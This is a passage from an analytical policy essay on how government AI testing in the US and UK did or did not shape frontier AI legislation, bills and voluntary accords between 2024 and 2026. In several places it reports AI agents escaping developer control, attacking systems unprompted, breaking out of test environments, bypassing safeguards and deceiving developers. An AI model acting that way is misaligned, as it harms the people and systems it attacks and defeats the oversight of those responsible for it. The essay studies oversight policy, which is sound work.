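In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed reporting duties for companies with large Pentagon AI contracts. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that contractors would have to disclose "concerning" behaviour by their models, including unprompted actions, and report national security incidents, such as stolen model weights, within 72 hours. The bill would use the government's position as a customer and would not depend on government tests.

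### Testing first, with a deadline

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act was the purest version of learning before regulating, though its sponsors wanted strict rules. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and a company that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

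Within 360 days of the Act becoming law, the energy secretary would have to recommend a detailed plan for federal oversight to Congress. According to LegisTrack, the plan would cover standards, licensing and governance structures, among other subjects, with yearly updates based on what the programme learned. Under the text on congress.wiki, it would also include options, which could include nationalisation, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise.

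Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require a named official to draw conclusions by a fixed date, unlike Britain's 2024 conditions or the learning period for spaceflight. It would also make providing the evidence compulsory, as Casper and colleagues recommended.

If the department took its full 90 days to start, it would have only about nine months to test the models, interpret the results and design a permanent system. AISI spent roughly its first year working out how to test. The yearly updates would allow for corrections, but the first plan would probably rely as much on outside expertise as on the department's own results. Congress could also choose not to act on the plan.

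### The fight over state laws

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combined much of this. It would have put CAISI into law with $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and required safety frameworks from large developers. In return, it would have overridden, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use the models.

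Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" because the federal government could run such rules better, and that state attorneys general would help enforce them. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Roll Call also quoted Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. Democrats in Congress objected to overriding state laws, and some Republicans did not want the regulation.

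The FRONTIER Act kept the draft's frontier provisions but narrowed the override of state law to the matters the Act itself regulates: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. This narrower override is easier to defend than a general ban, although California would still lose control of the law it had passed a year before.

For many members, the hardest part of the bill to accept concerned whether the federal government or California should set the rules. Test results had little bearing on this dispute, because knowing how well a model can hack would not help a legislator decide which government should regulate it.

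### Where the bills stood

Congress had apparently passed none of these bills by early December 2026. The table shows the latest known step for each main bill.

| Bill | Role of testing | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department tests, then proposes permanent rules | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI gets a basis in law; large developers assess their own models | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 |
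| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI tests by agreement | House committee approved it, 25 June |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations assess the largest developers | House referred it to two committees, 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Introduced in the House, 23 July |
| American AI Security Act | NSA tests before release | Introduced in the House, 18 September |

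LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the referral of the FRONTIER Act. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed party leaders in mid-September for a vote on their AI bill. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

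American statutes often open with a findings clause, in which Congress lists its reasons for acting. Neither the AI Security and Innovation Act nor the FRONTIER Act has one, so neither cites a government test. The House Science Committee's record of its June meeting lists votes and amendments but cites no test results.

One provision of the AI Security and Innovation Act could still reflect CAISI's tests. It would require the centre to work on several threats to AI systems, including jailbreaks and agent hijacking. CAISI had reported on both in its DeepSeek evaluation nine months earlier, so if the bill passed, it would be plausible that the tests had influenced the law. But the list also includes data leaks and tampering with models, and any security specialist could have written it. The provision would also only determine what CAISI studies.

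### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, before Congress had passed a law, the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month. The accord's commitments are voluntary. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

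Reuters gave more detail on 3 December, reporting in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Neither date depends on a government test. Auditors hired by the companies will check the companies' own controls, and the White House has not announced any role for CAISI's results, such as a score that would require a company to delay a release. CAISI's findings could inform the January standards, as could the companies' own accounts of what went wrong in July.

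Like the FRONTIER Act, the accord relies on private auditors, but the bill would license its auditors and fine companies up to $1 million a day. Supporters of the voluntary approach can point out that the companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months, while every bill was still waiting for a vote. It is too early to judge the quality of the audits because the deadline for hiring the auditors has not arrived.

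### Who CAISI answers to

CAISI's position became less secure during the autumn. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official told The Information that Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage CAISI. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI in June, when he was reportedly among the officials who told it to stop publishing.

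The AP followed on 8 November with an account from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The AP also found that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was about an eighth of AISI's.

The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI or issue a denial. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned his council of science advisers to report on risks and would ensure American leadership. The two news reports rely on unnamed officials and differ on whether the arrangement was a formal move of three people or an informal request to more than three.

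Critics told the AP that political appointees might alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others thought being close to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The events of June suggest that a tester who briefs the national cyber director every week is more likely to influence an order than one whose reports go through the Commerce Department. But Congress and the public would see less of what the tester found, and they could not easily tell whether a reassuring result had been softened.

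As part of the Commerce Department, CAISI was never independent in the way a court is. Its findings were protected mostly by NIST's long-standing habit of publishing measurements whether or not they suit the government of the day. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write part of that habit into law by requiring CAISI's publications to follow NIST's review procedures. But it would not require CAISI to publish anything, so a director who took instructions from the White House could keep every result private and still obey the Act.

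### Incidents, tests and the idea of losing control

The sponsors who named a reason for acting named the July breach. The House caucus had two months to use a government finding on nearly the same subject, AISI's September study of GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations, but in the passages Smalley quotes, the caucus cited the companies' incidents instead. This could suggest that incidents move lawmakers and tests do not. Incidents may be more persuasive because a breach has a named victim, while a sceptic can dismiss a simulation as artificial.

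But the incidents had not produced a federal law either. Four months after the breach, Congress had a caucus, several bills had stalled, and the only signed agreement was voluntary. The coal-mine explosions led to statutes within about a year, so it is too early to rule out a law in response to this breach.

Government tests may already have influenced Congress in another way, by giving lawmakers the terms in which they understood the breach. Weiss called this kind of influence enlightenment, and it is rarely acknowledged in citations. Houchin immediately saw the breach as an AI system escaping its developer's control rather than an ordinary security lapse at one company, and the June draft had dealt with that danger before most people had heard of a real case. The caucus also warned that AI had "drastically reduced the technical skills required" for cyberattacks, which is close to what AISI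 had been measuring since 2024.

The idea of losing control is easier to trace, and it traces back to companies and independent researchers rather than a government laboratory. After their experiments, California's SB 53 made a model's deception of its developer a reportable incident in 2025. The FRONTIER Act has a very similar clause and uses the same compute threshold and the same figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. AISI and CAISI had mostly published tests of how well a model can attack a computer system when told to, whereas nobody had told the agent to attack Hugging Face in July. The government results are a more likely source for what lawmakers said about hacking skill, though Anthropic had been giving Washington much the same warning since April.

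## 2024 to December 2026: Britain's promised AI law

Britain is the main test of the learn-then-regulate argument. In 2023 its ministers promised to learn first and write rules later, and AISI has since become the best-funded government evaluator. By December 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier models, although the governing party had promised one before it came to power.

### A promise, two delays and a lapsed plan

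In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, said a Labour government would replace the voluntary testing agreements with a statutory code and make AI companies share their test results. Labour's manifesto for the July election promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Kyle made his proposal two months before AISI's first tests, so the promise was not based on anything AISI found.

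The weakness of voluntary access was already public before the election. A committee of MPs had reported that some developers did not let the institute test their models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, since refusing broke an agreement from the AI summit of November 2023.

The King's Speech of July 2024 said that the new government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but its list of bills included none on AI. In November Kyle, by then technology secretary, expected a law within the following year that would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties and give AISI more independence from ministers. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had put the bill off, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that they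 had delayed it again because Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. A plan to require testing before release lapsed in 2026, according to the Guardian's report of 18 September.

The reported reasons for the delays of 2025 concerned relations with Washington and a dispute between AI companies and artists. Those may have been good reasons, but no test result could have shortened either delay. If ministers had been waiting to learn more from AISI, one would expect them to have explained the delays by what it still had to find out.

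### The case for doing without a statute

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system to MPs on 8 July 2026, in a hearing recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to share models before release. Narayan answered that the outcome mattered more than the legal mechanism. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had early access because of a statute. He also said that Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that it had gained this access through "state capacity". He did not rule out a statute, but said that anyone who wanted a different mechanism had to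 show that it would work as well.

This argument has considerable merit, because an inspector with compulsory powers might receive little beyond the model itself, without prototypes to attack or engineers to consult. But Narayan's comparison with other countries became weaker 25 days later, when the EU AI Office's power to demand access took effect.

Maynard also questioned how good the voluntary access was. He said AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send more detail. But he called Britain's access a "very tenuous ability", and the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks.

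Maynard then turned to *AI Scenarios 2030*, a government report that AISI had helped to write. It warned of "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan considered that scenario improbable but took it seriously because so much was at stake. He proposed studying the models closely, investing in British AI and making the whole of society more resilient. When Maynard said that Britain could not stop dangerous models from being released, Narayan agreed, and added that it could not stop highly capable Chinese models either.

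A minister and a member of Parliament had both heard the warning. They disagreed about whether Britain had enough power over foreign companies for a law to be worth passing, but neither disputed that the danger deserved a response.

### Seventeen days without new models

The voluntary system failed eleven weeks after the hearing. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews. That month Anthropic released a model that AISI had not tested.

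The developers restored access after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

AISI's scientists were as capable during those 17 days as before. Their skill had helped Britain win access, but the companies gave more weight to a request from their own government, which had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.

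It is less clear that a statute would have prevented the gap. Suppose British law had required AISI to test each new frontier model before a company sold it in Britain. A developer could have satisfied both governments by launching in America and holding the model back in Britain. If the White House had still relented when it did, British customers would have waited up to 17 days, plus the time the test took, but no company could have sold them a model that AISI had not examined. That would have given Britain something to bargain with. It would not have given Britain control, because AISI would still not have seen the model before its American release, and someone abroad could have used it to attack British computers in the meantime.

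Cavanaugh and Camilleri respond to the lost access by suggesting that AISI depend on it less. They want the institute to help set standards for private companies that test AI, support government purchasing, and research ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. This work would keep AISI useful if Washington intervened again, but it would not give lawmakers early warning about a new model.

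When he announced the resumption, Narayan argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that passing laws is not enough and that a government also needs expert institutions. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until 1833, when it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. His argument is fair, but those inspectors had a law to enforce and a legal right to enter mills. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no law to enforce and no legal right of entry.

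### Incidents and the cyber security bill

Narayan also promised in the 12 October speech to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was the closest the government came to an AI safety law. The bill expands the security duties of companies that provide important digital services. They would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). By November 2026 the bill had been in development for more than five years, according to Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026). Work on it therefore began before AISI existed, and only the AI amendments could have been influenced by AISI's tests.

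Those amendments were meant to protect organisations from AI-powered attacks and from what Narayan called "loss-of-control" risks. They would cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, measures to reduce risk to essential services, and reviews after something goes wrong.

Narayan's evidence was a recent attack on Australia's health system. He said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack like it, reports Woollacott (2026) in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. An OpenAI agent had got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the breach took months to come to light. A legislator could see a case for a reporting duty from that incident alone, without a laboratory suggesting one. In his account of the speech, Muncaster describes AISI as a tester and as one of the bodies that would work out how to contain such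 incidents, but he reports no AISI finding as a reason for the amendments.

The duties to report and review incidents thus have no link to AISI's tests. A link is plausible for the part of the amendments that covers loss of control, because AISI's September study of GPT-6 Astra came first and concerns the same danger. But the breaches of the summer and autumn explain that part at least as well, and ministers talked about those breaches.

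The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October and planned to follow it with secondary legislation and an industry consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Much would depend on those later rules. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that a reporting regime would succeed or fail based on which organisations it covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incident".

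Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the amendment as allowing far more than the collection of reports. On this reading, ministers would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and punish those that refused. The bill could cover a model's developer as a critical supplier to an energy company or data centre that relies on the model. Smith complained that the government had introduced such a power at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament would have perhaps one day to examine it.

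If Smith is right, the government was quietly taking a limited power to require testing while refusing to legislate for a general one. But Smith is an opponent, and ministers could write regulations that use only a little of the power. The bill was not yet law in early December. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

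### A law that had to come before the test

Britain did pass a law about testing AI models for one harm, the production of child sexual abuse images. Creating or possessing such images is a crime in Britain, even if software made them, so a developer that tested whether its model could produce them risked committing the crime if it did. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection groups to run these tests.

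The evidence for the proposal came from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and has them taken down. Its reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled in a year, from 199 to 426. This is a count of harm that had already happened, so the law has no link to a government test of a model.

Existing law stood in the way of testing, so it would have made little sense to wait for test results before changing it. This is the clearest British example of Casper and colleagues' point that some learning can begin only after legislation. The new law was also easy to pass, because it removed a legal risk from developers instead of adding a burden, and hardly anyone would defend the images. The children's charity NSPCC objected that the testing should be compulsory, but ministers would have found that harder to impose on companies based abroad.

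### Ten gaps in British law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had questioned Narayan in July under an earlier name, made the most detailed proposals for a British frontier AI law in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. Its inquiry had opened five weeks earlier with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind came next, and AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

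In its summary, the committee praises AISI's "invaluable work" but cites none of its test results. The dangers it names are recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. The committee presents AISI mainly as an institution with the right skills but too little power. It writes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

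The table takes the committee's ten gaps in order and sets beside each what a test could contribute.

| Gap | What a test could contribute |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Estimates of the risk, but not the choice of how much to accept |
| Statutory power to obtain models | Nothing |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Much of the work, if the tester has access |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | A check on whether containment holds, but no duty to contain |
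| Safety evidence before release | Part of the evidence |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Nothing |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | A reason to use the power |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | A warning before the weights are public |
| Liability and redress | Nothing |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |

Testing could partly fill three of the gaps, those on verification, evidence before release and open-weight models. No test could fill the other seven, which need a legal power, a duty or a political choice. Better tests would not protect an engineer who reports a danger, or establish whom a hospital could sue after a model damages its systems.

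Parliament could protect whistleblowers at once, but a power to halt a model needs much more thought about when ministers may use it. Members of the House of Lords had asked for such emergency powers in September, including an "AI kill switch". Kelly (2026) reported the reply, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that Britain also needed to rely less on foreign technology. If a hospital depends on an American model, switching it off would disrupt the hospital's work.

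The committee did not think filling the gaps one at a time would be enough. It suggested combining targeted legislation with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. None of this is binding, so there is no provision to grade. If Parliament gives AISI a right to obtain models, September's loss of access will be a more likely cause than any of AISI's findings.

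### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's greatest visible influence on British policy came twelve days after the committee's report. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November, and he read two passages aloud to a committee of MPs the next day. They told him AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They also believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

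Burnham then set out four principles, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Humans must be able to control AI at every level and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the companies. Policy should aim to get the most benefit from AI while closing down the dangers.

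The letter fits what Carol Weiss called enlightenment. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the prime minister had once needed persuading to appoint a cabinet minister for AI. Now he was telling Parliament that humans might lose control of AI, and he said his intervention had come partly from AISI.

But the published letter had reached Burnham only the day before, probably too late to have shaped the principles, which Byrne thought echoed many of his committee's own. Burnham had taken "considerable advice" on what to say, and AISI may have given him some of it in private. He had other sources too. He said leaders of the AI companies were worried themselves, and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

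The passages Burnham read out gave the directors' judgement of where the whole industry was heading, without scores or model names. He could use that judgement without knowing what counts as an apprentice-level hacking task, which may be why it spread further than most of AISI's measurements. It also contained nothing he could write into a statute, and he did not announce one.

### Why ministers still would not legislate

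Burnham wanted to work with other countries first, and planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to agree what he called "global guardrails". Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the government hoped for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. The government left open the possibility of acting at home before the talks finished.

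His case rests on more than a wish to delay. The leading developers are American and Chinese, and a model released in California or Beijing is available in Britain within minutes. If every large economy required the same checks, no developer could avoid them by releasing in one country last. Britain has also brought countries together on AI before. Its 2023 summit led to an international scientific review and to similar institutes in other countries.

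The plan depends on governments that Britain cannot control. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the United States and China must support it. President Trump opposed regulation, and his officials had interrupted AISI's testing two months earlier. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so even a successful compact would need a British statute to be enforceable in Britain. Britain could prepare that statute while negotiating the compact.

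Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a different reason on 6 December, when he rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that a British law could do little to restrain the technology because the United States and China dominate it. He said such a law could also leave Britain without access to models made abroad, including those it needs to defend itself against the dangers of AI.

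The point about defence is important. Woollacott reports that two government pilot schemes had used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. If criminals got such a model a month before British officials did, they would have a month to look for vulnerabilities with it before officials could use it to find and fix them.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. In the EU the figure was 11 per cent. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7 per cent. Even if the AI Act accounted for the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would have caused companies to delay or withhold only about four more releases in every hundred. That would be a real but modest effect, and the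 AI Act is a much wider law than the testing law Reynolds was rejecting. But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so companies might be more willing to delay releases there.

Developers already let AISI test their models voluntarily, so a duty to keep doing so would add little to their costs. The duty would constrain developers when they refuse testing or when another government tells them to stop. Reynolds's warning is most convincing about the second case, because a British law could then leave a developer facing conflicting demands from two governments.

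The day before Reynolds spoke, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, had called for independent evaluation to become an established requirement for developing advanced AI, as safety checks are for aircraft and medicines. She wanted developers to give independent researchers access to models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release. She also compared worldwide spending on AI, more than £2 trillion a year, with AISI's £80 million. Metreweli presumably had access to at least as much secret evidence about the risks as Reynolds, yet they took different positions on testing.

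### What kind of knowledge is missing

Narayan said the voluntary system worked, Burnham wanted agreement with other countries, and Reynolds feared losing access. None of them raised Sunak's question of 2023 about how anyone could write laws for something they did not fully understand.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October the government was struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address and how far they should go. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. AISI's directors did not know whether AI would soon be able to improve itself without human help. Burnham treated the directors' uncertainty as a reason to move faster, though any of this could also have supported a minister's argument for waiting.

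Reynolds could also claim to be following the 2024 policy. One of its conditions for legislating was that binding measures should reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation. A law that foreign developers could avoid by skipping Britain would fail on both counts. Ministers did not know whether developers would do this. They could learn something about it from release dates in Europe or by asking the companies, but AISI's tests cannot show how OpenAI or the White House would respond to an Act of Parliament, because they measure what models do.
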